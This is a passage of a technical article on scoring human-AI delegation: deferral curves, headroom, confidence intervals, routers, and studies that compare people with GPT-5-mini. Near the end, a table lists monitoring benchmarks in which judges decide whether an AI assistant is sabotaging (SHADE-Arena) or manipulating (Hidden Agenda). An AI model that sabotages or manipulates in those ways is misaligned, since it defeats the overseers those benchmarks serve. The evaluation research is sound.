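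*Gatekeeper* (2025), also about cascades, uses "ideal deferral" for a different curve, which levels off at the larger model's accuracy. That level is a true upper limit only if the larger model gets right everything the smaller one does. If the human in the example went first and passed items to the more accurate AI, this curve would level off at the AI's accuracy of 75%, but the confidence ordering in the table reaches 79% by leaving 20 items with the human, and the oracle reaches 85%.

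Policy X defers 25 items and scores 76%. At the same deferral rate, random deferral would score 71.25% and the oracle 85%, so X covers 35% of the distance between them:

(76 − 71.25) ÷ (85 − 71.25) = 0.35

X captures only 10% of the headroom, which is measured from the accuracy of giving everything to the AI and so shows whether delegating was worthwhile. The 35% shows how well X picked its 25 items, given that it had to pick 25. A policy can choose far better than chance and still barely beat the AI alone, because random deferral to a weaker human scores well below the AI alone. The confidence ordering would score about 78.3% at this rate, which is 51% of the distance.

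### The area under the curve

The area under a deferral curve is the team's accuracy averaged over all deferral rates. For random deferral and for the oracle, it follows directly from the four-way table:

random area = (p_A + p_H) ÷ 2

oracle area = oracle accuracy − (q_H² + q_A²) ÷ 2

The second formula subtracts the areas of the two triangles missing from the corners, one where the curve climbs and one where it falls. In the example, the random area is 0.675 and the oracle area is 0.85 − (0.01 + 0.0625) ÷ 2, or 0.814. The confidence ordering has an area of 0.719 if straight lines join the points in the table.

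These numbers mean little without their limits. Warren and Dras warn that the two models' accuracies determine the absolute size of the area, so it is mostly useful for ranking methods on the same task. In their tests, random deferral had an area of 0.83 on a set of easy science questions, while the best practical method on a set of common-sense questions reached only 0.52. A normalised area corrects for this:

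normalised area = (area − random area) ÷ (oracle area − random area)

This ratio is 0 for random deferral, 1 for the oracle and negative for an ordering worse than random. The confidence ordering has a ratio of 0.044 ÷ 0.139, or about 0.32.

Normalising the area does not change which deferral rates it averages over. The confidence ordering's area is 0.719, lower than the AI's accuracy alone (0.75), even though the team's accuracy peaks at 0.79. This is because the team does worse than the AI alone at deferral rates above 44%, which make up more than half of the average.

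### Other ways to summarise a curve

The common summaries measure different things. For the confidence ordering in the example, they give:

| Summary | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Average accuracy over all deferral rates | 0.719 |
| Normalised area | Position between random deferral and the oracle | 32% |
| Peak accuracy | Highest point on the curve | 79%, at 20% deferral |
| Cost of matching | Lowest deferral rate that equals the better party alone | 0% |

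Peak accuracy is the natural choice for someone who can use any deferral rate, but it does not account for human effort. It also tends to be too high when the evaluator picks the peak on the same items used to compute it.

The cost of matching is useful when the more expensive party is also the more accurate one. In the example the AI is both cheaper and more accurate, so every policy can match it by never deferring, and the cost of matching is zero. If the human scored 90%, the measure would show how much human work the team could save without losing accuracy.

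*R2-ROUTER* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports three measures together for routers, which are programs that choose among language models: area under the curve, peak quality and the cost of matching the best single model. Its horizontal axis is the money spent, because a long answer from one model can cost more than a short answer from another. In one test, three routers reached the same peak quality of 0.79, but their areas were 0.71, 0.72 and 0.76, and they needed 51%, 48% and 32% of the best single model's cost to match it. In another test, the ranking of two of the routers depended on the measure, though the margins were about as small as the variation between runs.

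*LLM Router* subtracts the area that fixed models alone would achieve, so a router gets no credit for a trade-off that users could make by choosing a cheaper or more expensive model. It also reports the average distance from the points on the curve to the corner of the graph that represents the oracle. This average depends on which settings the evaluator tested, because a cluster of settings at one end of the curve counts more than a single setting elsewhere.

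### Do small accuracy gaps flatter a policy?

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SATER* that some summaries inflate a router's score when the two models are almost equally accurate, a problem they call performance gap bias. The scores they criticize include two from RouteLLM, an earlier system for choosing between a weaker and a stronger language model. One is the average share of the accuracy gap between the two models that the router closes, and the other is the share of questions the stronger model must take to close a given part of that gap.

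We can test the objection by changing only the gap. The table compares the 100-item example with a version in which the human correctly answers 13 more of the items the AI gets right. The scoring method's normalised area is 32% in both.

| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 75% |
| Human alone | 60% | 73% |
| Only the human right | 10 | 10 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | 12 |
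| Random area | 0.675 | 0.740 |
| Area of the scoring method | 0.719 | 0.771 |
| Average share of the gap closed | 0.79 | 2.05 |
| Items an oracle must move from human to AI to match the AI alone | 15 | 2 |

The last two rows support the objection. The average share closed is the area minus the weaker party's accuracy, divided by the gap, so a 2-point gap magnifies every gain. Random deferral scores 0.5 in both cases, so checking only that baseline doesn't reveal the problem. The number of items an oracle must move also falls from 15 to 2, although the headroom is 10 points in both versions.

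Part of the advantage is real, however, because a badly chosen deferral lowers accuracy less on average when the human and the AI are nearly equally accurate. At a deferral rate of 20%, the confidence ordering covers 54% of the distance from random deferral to the oracle and reaches 79% accuracy. Covering the same share of the distance in the narrow-gap version would give 80.2%. A summary should keep this 1.2-point difference without the distortion from dividing by the gap. Accuracy at a stated deferral rate does that, as long as the random and oracle figures appear beside it.

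Shen and colleagues propose a ratio to ideal routing instead. They rescale the graph so that random routing has an area of 0.5, then divide the router's gain over 0.5 by the gain of ideal routing. This division can reverse a comparison. With one small model, their method had a larger area on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, than on MATH-500 (0.643 against 0.622), but a smaller ratio (0.37 against 0.61). Ideal routing could gain about 0.38 over random on GSM8K but only 0.20 on MATH-500, so the method's smaller gain on MATH-500 was a larger share of the possible gain.

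These figures assume that the stronger model answers every question correctly. Shen and colleagues argue that a strong model's wrong answers are often still informative, that future models will probably solve more of the hard questions, and that a router should not improve its score by keeping hopeless questions away from the stronger model. But under this assumption, the ratio measures how well the router finds the small model's mistakes. Applied to people, the assumption would have the same flaw as treating every moderator's decision as correct. Shen and colleagues note that the ratio also works with the stronger model's actual answers. That version is better for scoring delegation to a fallible human.

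### Comparisons that mislead

When two curves cross, the better method depends on how many cases the human can handle. Soen and colleagues trained a scoring function once for each method and moved its threshold to draw the curve. On PathMNIST, a collection of small tissue images, one comparison method did well at deferral rates below about 30% but much worse than theirs at higher rates. A hospital with few spare specialists could reasonably choose a different method from a hospital with many.

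The area under a full curve does not show such crossings. Warren and Dras tested an ordering based on entropy, a measure of how widely the small model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, its average accuracy over all deferral rates was 77.3%, compared with 76.4% for random deferral. Over the first 20%, it averaged 75.5%, slightly less than the 75.7% for random deferral. Someone who plans to defer rarely could therefore choose this ordering for its larger full area and do no better than with random deferral. For this reason, Warren and Dras also report the area up to deferral rates of 20% and 40%.

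Comparing the share of questions that each method must defer to reach a given accuracy can be more informative than comparing either area. On a set of hard science questions, deferring the answers that the small model rated least probable gave a full area of 0.708, and Warren and Dras's method raised it only to 0.722. But their method needed to defer only 8.6% of the questions to exceed the accuracy that the simpler method reached by deferring 20%.

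Two methods can also differ greatly on average but hardly at all at their peaks. Mozannar and Sontag compared methods on chest X-rays with a simulated expert, and gave each method the same coverage by sorting the images by score and cutting the list at the same place. For detecting an enlarged heart, with an expert who was right 50% or 70% of the time depending on the image, their method led by an average of 0.032 AUROC over all levels of coverage. (AUROC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.) The best points on the two curves differed by only 0.002. They note that a positive average does not prove that one curve is higher everywhere, although in their graphs it was.

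Their earlier comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, did not match the deferral rates. The simulated expert was right 94% of the time on 50 of the categories and guessed on the rest. The other method compared the classifier's confidence with a separate network's estimate of whether the expert would be right.

| | Mozannar and Sontag's method | Confidence comparison |
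|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| Coverage | 74.5% | 86.7% |
| Deferral rate | 25.5% | 13.3% |
| Classifier accuracy on the items it kept | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| Expert accuracy on the deferred items | 76.1% | 64.4% |

The new method scores 1.9 points higher but defers to the expert almost twice as often. We can't tell from the table whether the confidence comparison would have scored as high if it had also deferred 25.5% of items. The classifier's higher accuracy on the items it keeps doesn't answer this, since selective accuracy usually rises when an AI keeps fewer items. The expert's accuracy is better evidence for the new method, because the method deferred more items and the expert was right on a larger share of them.

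Charging for the expert's time gives a partial answer. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* shows how to turn each point on a deferral curve into a line. If the team's error is E at deferral rate δ, its total cost is E + c × δ, where c is the charge per deferred item. The lines for the two CIFAR-100 results cross at c = 0.15. The new method's result is better if the expert's time on one item is worth less than 0.15 of a right answer, and the confidence comparison's result is better if it is worth more.

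One point from each method is sometimes enough to show which is better. When the simulated expert was equally good at all 100 categories, the confidence comparison reached 94.7% accuracy while deferring 36.7% of the items, and the new method reached 94.6% while deferring 50.9%. The confidence comparison is therefore at least as good in this case whatever the penalty for each deferral, though its lead in accuracy alone is negligible. The new method deferred more often in all ten versions of the experiment, so none of them compares the two methods at the same deferral rate.

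### The causal effect of deferring

The slope of a deferral curve has a causal meaning, which Palomba and colleagues work out. They treat deferral like a medical treatment, whose effect on each item is the human's result minus the AI's, hᵢ − aᵢ. Their framework connects this effect to the team's gain:

gain over the AI alone = deferral rate × average effect on the deferred items

Policy X gains 1 point from deferring 25% of the items, so the average effect is 0.04 more right answers per deferred item. On the graph, this is the slope of the line from the AI-alone endpoint to the policy's point. Papers usually report only the gain, which can look small just because the system defers rarely. With CIFAR-10 photographs and answers from real people, the best system's average effect was about 0.27 when it deferred 10% of the items (a team gain of about 2.7 points) and 0.02 when it deferred all of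 them (about 1.9 points).

A policy can defer too many items even when the average effect of deferral is positive. In the confidence ordering, deferring 40 items gains one right answer, an average effect of +0.025 per item. But the first 20 deferrals gain four right answers and the next 20 lose three, an effect of −0.15 per item for the second group, so the policy should stop earlier.

The effect of deferral on accuracy at the threshold equals the slope of the curve at that point. If it is positive, deferring slightly more would raise accuracy, and if it is negative, deferring slightly less would. At a smooth peak it is zero. Palomba and colleagues estimate this effect with regression discontinuity, which compares items just above and just below the threshold. On artificial data, they found an effect of +0.49 at a deferral rate of 40%, no clear effect at 50–60% and −0.36 at 80%. The team's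 accuracy was highest at 50–60%, as expected from these slopes.

How much of the curve an organisation can recover depends on its records:

| Answers on record | What they reveal about the curve |
|---|---|
| Both parties' answers to every item | The whole curve |
| The AI's answers to every item, the human's to deferred items only | The curve from zero up to the current deferral rate |
| One answer per item, from whoever handled it | The current point, and an estimate of the slope there |

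The middle row covers the online platform that runs its model on every post. The platform can find its accuracy at a lower deferral rate by replacing its staff's answers on the lowest-scoring deferred posts with the AI's recorded answers. It cannot extend the curve to higher rates, because its staff have judged only the deferred posts. In every row, drawing the curve or estimating its slope also requires the deferral scores, or at least the items' order by score.

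Estimates of the slope are much less precise than the other figures. On four real datasets, most of the effects that Palomba and colleagues estimated at the threshold were statistically indistinguishable from zero, likely, they say, because the test sets were small and accuracy often changed little between neighbouring deferral rates. The method also assumes that each party's accuracy changes smoothly with the score, which data can disprove but never confirm.

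Average effects are easier to estimate, but they can still change the conclusion that the curve suggests. On a task of classifying galaxy photographs, the team's accuracy rose slightly above the AI's at deferral rates of 10% and 20%. Neither gain remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests, and the estimated effects were negative at deferral rates above 30%.

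A single curve of overall team accuracy can also hide differences between groups. On chest X-rays, deferring 20% of the cases raised accuracy on the deferred male patients by about 0.26. The estimated effects for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helped men but not women, although the results for women are also compatible with a modest benefit that the test set was too small to detect.

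## Estimating the scores from limited data

The scores so far describe the recorded items exactly. How a policy will do on the next batch of work is less certain, because a small sample gives only a rough answer. If the 100 items in the running example are a random sample of the work, policy X's scores have these 95% intervals, from a method whose ranges contain the true value in at least 95% of samples:

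| Score | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | 76% | 66% to 84% |
| Regret | 9 points | 4 to 16 points |
| Allocation accuracy | 74% | 57% to 88% |

Allocation accuracy has the widest interval because it uses only the 35 discordant items. The interval easily includes 71%, the score for always using the AI. Policy X's one-point lead in team accuracy comes from six gains and five losses, so the true difference could plausibly be from about −5.5 to 7.5 points. Halving these intervals takes about four times as many items.

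### Choosing the best fixed allocation on the test set

Headroom needs more care because it depends on which party is better. If an organisation chose the AI as the baseline before the test, the headroom is the 10 items out of 100 that only the human got right, with an ordinary interval of about 5 to 18 points. But evaluators usually pick the better party from the test results, and the ordinary interval ignores the possibility that the human might have come out ahead in another sample.

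Shihab and colleagues derive an interval that allows for the choice. The evaluator calculates an exact interval for the oracle's accuracy and one for each party's accuracy, then combines their limits:

lower limit = oracle's lower limit − highest of the parties' upper limits

upper limit = oracle's upper limit − highest of the parties' lower limits

A negative lower limit is set to zero. For 95% coverage overall, each separate interval needs a confidence level above 95%. The oracle's interval gets half of the permitted 5% error and the parties' intervals share the other half equally, so with two parties the levels are 97.5% for the oracle and 98.75% for each party. In the 100-item example, the corrected interval for headroom runs from 0 to about 29 points.

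The 9.7-point gap that Shihab and colleagues found with eight models on ARC-Challenge, the science test, had an ordinary paired interval of 6.6 to 13.6 points and a corrected interval of 1.6 to 18.1. The corrected interval still excludes zero, but the gap could be quite small. In a pilot with four models and half as many questions, the ordinary interval (5.3 to 15.3 points) excluded zero, but the corrected one (0 to 22.5) did not.

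The correction is deliberately cautious. A less conservative alternative is to choose the baseline on some of the items and measure the gap on the rest, where an ordinary interval is valid. In the pilot, this gave an interval of 6.6 to 23.2 points from only 75 test questions. This method measures the gap to the chosen model, which may not be the best one. That gap is more useful to an organisation that already knows which party would do all the work without delegation.

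### Two biases in opposite directions

The estimated headroom tends to be too small. Suppose a human and an AI are each right 70% of the time, independently, so that the oracle scores 91% and the true headroom is 21 points. In a sample of 100 items, one of them will usually score a little higher by chance, and the evaluator takes that score as the best fixed allocation. The higher score averages about 72.6%, while the oracle's estimated score still averages 91%, so the estimated headroom averages only 18.4 points. Shihab and colleagues prove that the estimate is never too large on average. The error shrinks in larger samples and nearly vanishes when either the human or the AI is clearly better, because the better one then scores higher in almost every sample.

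A ceiling built from estimated success rates tends to be too high. It also involves taking the larger of two noisy numbers, but here the larger number is the result and not something to subtract. Suppose both parties have a 50% chance on some item, so that no choice made in advance can do better than 50%. The estimated ceiling depends on how many answers the evaluator has from each:

| Answers from each party | Average estimated ceiling |
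|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 30 | 55% |
| No limit | 50% |

With one answer each, the estimate is the hindsight oracle's score. Splitting the items into many small groups has the same effect. If an evaluator treated each of the 100 items in the example as its own group, the "attainable" ceiling would be 85% instead of the 79% that the two item types allow.

*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* connects this error with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to look better than it is. If all the answers are independent, the average error for M parties with k answers each is at most √(ln M ÷ (2k)). For the paper's 11 models and 30 answers each, this bound is 20 points, too loose to use as a correction. Because the error inflates the ceiling, less of the oracle's score is attributed to luck, and estimates of the luck premium tend to be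 too low.

Bahuguna (2026) measured the inflation directly in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*. Self-consistency means drawing several answers from a language model and returning the most common one. The study tested two small models on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The decision on each question was how many answers to draw, from 1 to 64, rather than which party should answer. Picking the best number for each question with hindsight gave a ceiling 14 points above a single answer for Qwen2.5-7B and 17 points above for Llama-3-8B.

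Bahuguna then split each question's answers into random halves, chose the best number on one half and scored it on the other, and repeated this 500 times. The ceiling fell by 2.2 points for Qwen, from 46.1% to 43.9%, and by 2.6 points for Llama, from 40.7% to 38.1%. Halves of 32 answers can't test a vote among 64, and in a further check that tried to account for this, the estimated inflation was 4 to 5 points. The cross-validated ceiling is biased in the opposite direction, because the best number is harder to identify from half the answers. The true ceiling is probably between the original and cross-validated figures.

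The hindsight oracle's score also rises with the number of answers, but for a different reason, since more answers give it more chances to find a right one. In *The Capability Frontier* (2026), an oracle with one answer from each model cut a leading model's error rate by 66.1% on average across the benchmarks, and an oracle with ten answers from each cut it by 82.4%. Two oracles' scores are comparable only if both oracles choose from the same number of answers.

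### Why the captured share is unstable

The captured share divides one uncertain number by another. One more or one fewer right answer changes the share by 4 percentage points if the headroom is 25 items, but by 50 points if it is two items. Shihab and colleagues therefore report the share only when the lower limit for the headroom is above zero.

The gain and the headroom also come from the same items, so an interval for the share has to let them vary together. The bootstrap, which imitates new samples by redrawing from the existing one, can do this:

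1. Draw n items at random from the n test items, with replacement. Keep each item's human result, AI result and allocation together.
2. Find the best fixed allocation in the new sample, then the headroom and the policy's gain.
3. Divide the gain by the headroom.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose a policy for the 100-item example sends nine of the ten human-only items to the human and makes no other mistake, so its captured share is 90%. If the evaluator resamples only the gain and keeps the headroom fixed at 10, the interval runs from about 40% to 150%, although no policy can capture more than 100%. Resampling the gain and headroom together gives roughly 70% to 100%, because a sample with few human-only items lowers both.

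For policy X, the joint method gives an interval of roughly −90% to 60% around its estimate of 10%. Real studies can be just as uncertain. Bahuguna tested a rule that stopped early if most of the first eight answers agreed and otherwise voted among 64. With Qwen, the rule's captured share was 0.8%, with an interval from −89.1% to 68.1%. Bahuguna had predicted beforehand that the share would be at most 10%. The point estimate fits that prediction, but, as Bahuguna acknowledges, the interval includes much higher shares.

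### Setting thresholds and baselines on separate data

A deferral threshold chosen on the test items can also overfit those items, so evaluators usually set it on separate ones. *To Ask or Not to Ask* uses 70% of its data for training, 10% for setting thresholds and 20% for the final test. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds on 40% of the items and report results on the other 60%.

Tuning a rule on the test set tends to inflate its score, so a low score can still be evidence against the rule. Bahuguna's second rule used the model's uncertainty about each word, with a threshold picked from 40 candidates on the same 151 questions used to score it. It still captured less than 1% of the headroom for either model.

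The baseline, like the policy, should be chosen without using the test data, especially when future work will differ from past work. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, studied language-model routers meant to avoid harmful answers. Their main dataset has 393 requests in seven categories, with results from 44 models. They compared a fixed model chosen on training data with one chosen in hindsight on the test data. When both sets of requests were random samples from the same categories, the model chosen in hindsight had a rate of harmful answers 0.3 to 3.0 points lower, depending on the number of models. When the test categories were absent from the training data, its rate was 4.5 to 11.3 points lower.

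That difference is large enough to reverse the verdict on a router. These are the rates of harmful answers on new categories:

| | Choosing between 2 models | Choosing among 44 models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model chosen on test data | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed model chosen on training data | 23.0% | 11.3% |
| Router | 22.3% | 8.2% |

The router loses to a baseline that nobody could have picked in advance, but on average it beats the one an organisation could have used. Little of this gain came from choosing request by request. In 91.5% of cases in a separate run with two models, the router never departed from the training-data choice. Bhatti and Vaddina also found the opposite error, where tuning the router on the test set made it appear to win at every pool size.

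The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 11.3-point figure comes from counting an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges rated it harmful. With one of the judges alone, the figure was 1.2 points. Only three of seven safety datasets met the paper's preregistered test for a larger loss under changed conditions. Delegation between one human and one AI offers only two fixed allocations, but a new kind of item can still change which is better.

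### Whose answers stand for the human?

The human column of the four-way table can hold one person's answers, a majority vote or an average over several people, and each choice gives a different oracle. Suppose three people answer the 25 items that the AI gets wrong in the example. Two of the three are right on 10 of these items, and only one is right on the other 15.

| Human reference | AI errors the human gets right | Oracle accuracy |
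|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three | 10 | 85% |
| One person, on average | 11.7 | 86.7% |
| Any of the three | 25 | 100% |

Here the majority vote gives a lower oracle than a single person does, because it discards every right answer that only one person gave. If nobody had been right on those 15 items, the single-person oracle would be 81.7%, and the majority-vote oracle would be higher. A system that sends each item to one person should be scored against the single-person oracle, calculated for each person separately and then averaged.

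The choice can also change the best fixed allocation. On one of Xu and colleagues' deception tests, the AI was more accurate than the average individual but less accurate than the majority. The effect is even stronger in the camera-trap data of *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, where the agreed answer of several volunteers counts as the truth. A single volunteer was right 96.1% of the time, the AI 97.2% and an oracle choosing between them 99.4%, so the headroom was 2.2 points. If the volunteers' consensus is used as the human answer, the human scores 100% by definition and the headroom is zero.

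A group's answers also take more work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses the most common answer among three raters, so its oracle sends each human-handled item to all three. At the earlier penalty of 0.2 right answers per human-handled item, the penalty for three raters would be 0.6.

### Do people answer deferred items as they did alone?

If people answer deferred items differently, replaying a policy on their old answers misstates its score by:

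change in team accuracy = deferral rate × change in human accuracy on the deferred items

The camera-trap study measured such changes with 198 people. Each judged 80 photographs that the AI had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. With no message about the AI, people were right 58.4% of the time. When they were told that the AI had deferred, but not what it had predicted, they were right 61.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that the message made people expect a hard image and concentrate more, but the experiment did not test this.

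Seeing the AI's prediction lowered people's accuracy, mainly because wrong predictions misled them. On the photographs that the AI had misclassified, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with an average of 50.6% in the other conditions.

The system in that study deferred only 1% of photographs, so a 3.5-point improvement on those would raise team accuracy by 0.035 points. Policy X defers 25% of its items, so the same improvement would raise team accuracy by 0.9 points, almost as much as its lead over the AI. The researchers doubt that the effects they found in the study will hold for other data or tasks.

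Shi and colleagues found a similar problem with more elaborate forms of help. In one condition, an AI divided each task into parts and suggested answers for the parts it was confident about. Human accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that the AI got wrong when working alone. The share of items that only the humans got right therefore dropped from 13.2% to about 8%. The researchers did not treat the comparison as proof that the help caused the change. Still, AI-assisted answers are a poor substitute for independent ones in the four-way table, even if they are more accurate.

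The mix of deferred items can matter too. An AI tends to be unsure about whatever was rare in its training data, so deferral systems often send people a disproportionate share of those cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three such systems on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the systems deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rare ones.

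To see how such a mix affects people, the researchers asked 226 participants to each classify 150 galaxy photographs as smooth or not smooth. All the photographs came from the same pool of deferred images, and only the proportions differed.

| Share of smooth galaxies shown | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

People did worse on whichever class was more common. Those who saw a lopsided mix were also more likely to be wrong when they switched to the other answer after a long run of identical answers, perhaps because they expected a more even split and doubted their own judgment. That explanation comes from an exploratory analysis. The result complicates deferral curves, because moving the threshold changes the mix of items the human sees and may therefore change their answers to items they were already assigned.

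Workload might have a similar effect. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person whose accuracy first rises with practice and then falls with fatigue, so each deferral affects how well the person handles later items. Its evidence comes from simulated people, and Pesenti and colleagues saw no decline over their 150 photographs. If fatigue sets in over a full working day, a curve built from short sessions will be too optimistic at high deferral rates, where the human handles the most items.

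## How close machine-chosen allocations come to the oracle

A machine that allocates items needs a rule for choosing between the AI and the human based on what it can measure. The main rules differ in how much information about the human they use.

| Rule | What it uses | When the human gets the item | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The AI's confidence | Confidence is below a cutoff | Many deferred items are too hard for the human as well |
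| Comparison | The AI's confidence and an estimate of the human's chance of being right | The human's estimate is higher | An error in either estimate picks the wrong party |
| Joint training | Training items with correct answers and human answers | The learned rule favours the human | It needs many human answers and fits only the people who gave them |
| Later fitting | A finished AI, plus records of when it and the human were right | The learned score passes a cutoff | It can overfit a small set of records |
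| Conformal prediction | A set of plausible labels for each item, plus each person's past accuracy by label | The set has more than one label | It overlooks differences between items that share a label |

Suppose the AI is 55% confident on two items, and people get items like the first right 80% of the time but items like the second only 30%. A 60% threshold sends both to the human, while the comparison rule sends only the first. The comparison rule approximates the best possible deferral rule, which uses the true chances that the AI and the human are right.

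Joint training lets the AI specialise in the items people find hard, but it ties the system to a particular team. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) points out that the system typically has to be retrained when the team or its members' accuracy changes. Fitting the allocation rule after the AI is trained avoids retraining the AI, which matters for large models, but can't change what the AI is good at.

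### People and GPT-5-mini on eight kinds of task

The study by Xu and colleagues is one of the clearest tests of threshold and comparison rules on real human answers, because it reports all four cells of the four-way table. The researchers gathered 1,886 items from nine datasets and recruited 424 people online, of whom 420 passed the attention checks. Three to five people answered each item and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and gave its confidence each time. The results below are for the 952 test items, which come from eight of the datasets.

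The researchers calibrated the human and AI confidence ratings, then chose thresholds for each dataset, treating the three smallest as one group. Their simplest rule used a threshold on the AI's confidence. Another rule sent an item to the human only if the AI's confidence was below one threshold and the human's was above a second.

| Allocation | Items right, of 952 | Accuracy | Captured share |
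|---|---|---|---|
| All to the human majority | 475 | 49.9% | −213% |
| All to the AI | 656 | 68.9% | 0% |
| Threshold on the AI's confidence | 659 | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Thresholds on both confidences | 660 | 69.3% | 4.7% |
| Hindsight oracle | 741 | 77.8% | 100% |

The best rule gained four right answers, out of the 85 that only the human majority got right.

Even this small gain depended on information a delegator normally wouldn't have. People rated their confidence when they answered, so whenever the AI's confidence is below its threshold, the two-threshold rule needs a human answer before it can decide whose answer to use. It therefore takes up human time even on some items it leaves with the AI. The rule that used only the AI's confidence gained three items.

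The best rule sent the human nine of the 85 items that only the human got right. Its net gain was four, so it must also have sent the human five items that only the AI got right. A fair coin tossed 14 times splits at least as unevenly as nine to five about 42% of the time, so these data can't show that the rule beats the AI alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points.

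They had planned for a larger effect. They chose their sample size using an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues (2025), which reported accuracies of 87.7% for the AI, 80.6% for people and 89.3% for a hybrid of the two. The hybrid's gain of 1.6 points over the AI alone was four times the gain they found, and people in the earlier study were only seven points less accurate than the AI, compared with 19 points in theirs.

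### Why low confidence picked the wrong items

The thresholds themselves were not the main problem. When Xu and colleagues tried every possible threshold on the test items and kept the best, accuracy rose only to 69.5%, or 7.1% of the headroom. Adding the human's confidence did not raise that limit. The AI's average confidence in each group of items shows why:

| Group | Items | Average AI confidence |
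|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 0.811 |
| Only the AI right | 266 | 0.766 |
| Only the human right | 85 | 0.652 |
| Neither right | 211 | 0.521 |

The AI's confidence is lower on its errors, averaging about 0.56, compared with about 0.79 on the items it gets right. But among those errors, confidence is lowest on the ones that people can't correct. So as the threshold rises from zero, the first items sent to the human tend to be ones that nobody got right. These outnumber the items that only the human got right by about two and a half to one, and each uses human time without adding a right answer.

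Raising the threshold enough to defer more of the human-only items also defers items that only the AI gets right. The nine human-only items that the rule deferred had an average confidence of 0.245. The other 76 averaged 0.700, not far below the 0.766 average of the AI-only items.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an identity that explains this kind of failure. The paper studies an AI judge that scores several answers to a question and picks the best, with the option of consulting a more reliable source:

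expected gain from consulting = chance that the judge is wrong × average improvement when it is wrong

A signal of the judge's uncertainty may predict the first factor and still be a poor guide to the gain, if it says nothing about the second or moves it the other way. In Landesberg's setting, the second source is correct by definition, so consulting it never makes the answer worse. A human can replace a right answer with a wrong one, so delegation needs another term:

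expected gain from deferring = P(AI wrong) × P(human right, given AI wrong) − P(AI right) × P(human wrong, given AI right)

This equals the human's chance of being right minus the AI's, the same difference that the best possible deferral rule uses, but here it is split into a part that can be inferred from the AI's confidence and a part that can't.

Xu and colleagues report enough data to calculate every term. They give separate results for 122 test items on which the AI was least confident, mostly the bottom tenth of each dataset.

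| | 122 least confident items | Other 830 items |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 62% | 27% |
| Human right, given AI wrong | 25% | 30% |
| **Gain from correcting the AI** | **15.6 points** | **8.0 points** |
| AI right | 38% | 73% |
| Human wrong, given AI right | 48% | 40% |
| **Loss from replacing right answers** | **18.0 points** | **29.4 points** |
| **Net effect of deferring them all** | **−2.5 points** | **−21.4 points** |

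The AI is more than twice as likely to be wrong when its confidence is low. However, people are slightly less likely to correct its errors on these items, and more likely to answer incorrectly when it is right. Deferring all 122 items to people would result in three fewer right answers. The best rule for this subset deferred only some of them and got 51 right, compared with 46 for the AI alone and 65 for the oracle, which closed 26% of the gap between the AI and the oracle. In an analysis of majority votes, that improvement was not statistically significant.

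### Better signals than a narrow lead

Landesberg tested the same problem on 5,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each question and picked the one with the highest score. A narrow margin between the top two scores is the obvious sign of doubt, so one test let the judge consult reference scores on the quarter of questions with the narrowest margins. The chosen answers then had an average quality of 0.796 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.795 when the quarter was chosen at random, and 0.834 when it was chosen with perfect knowledge of how much each consultation would improve the answer.

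Landesberg found that a wide margin made an error slightly less likely, but the errors tended to be worse, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores. In a sample of 500 questions, the top two scores were tied 99% of the time, so the margin was almost always zero and couldn't be used to rank the questions.

Asking GPT-5 for a range around each score worked better. Wider ranges went with more errors and, more strongly, with worse ones. With the same budget, choosing by range width captured 26% of the possible gain over random choice, compared with 5% for the margin, and it did about as well on 150 held-out questions. The 95% ranges were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time. They were still useful for deciding when to consult, because that depends on how the questions rank, not on the exact probabilities.

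It is still unclear whether such ranges would help with delegation to people. They predicted how bad the judge's error was, but a delegator needs to know whether a particular person would avoid that error.

### Where the missed answers were

The eight datasets contribute very different amounts to the headroom Xu and colleagues found. The last three in the table consist of conversations or activity logs, and the task is to judge whether an AI assistant in them is behaving suspiciously.

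| Dataset | Items | AI | Human majority | Oracle | Only the human right | Net gain of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 180 | 86.7% | 69.4% | 92.8% | 11 | 3 |
| QuALITY (questions on long stories) | 180 | 80.6% | 61.1% | 89.4% | 16 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench (mixed reasoning) | 232 | 61.6% | 29.7% | 68.5% | 16 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 88 | 68.2% | 44.3% | 78.4% | 9 | 1 |
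| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 88 | 19.3% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 5 | 0 |
| Hidden Agenda (manipulation) | 60 | 81.7% | 83.3% | 93.3% | 7 | 0 |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage) | 64 | 57.8% | 42.2% | 79.7% | 14 | 0 |
| Web of Lies (false claims) | 60 | 81.7% | 73.3% | 93.3% | 7 | 0 |

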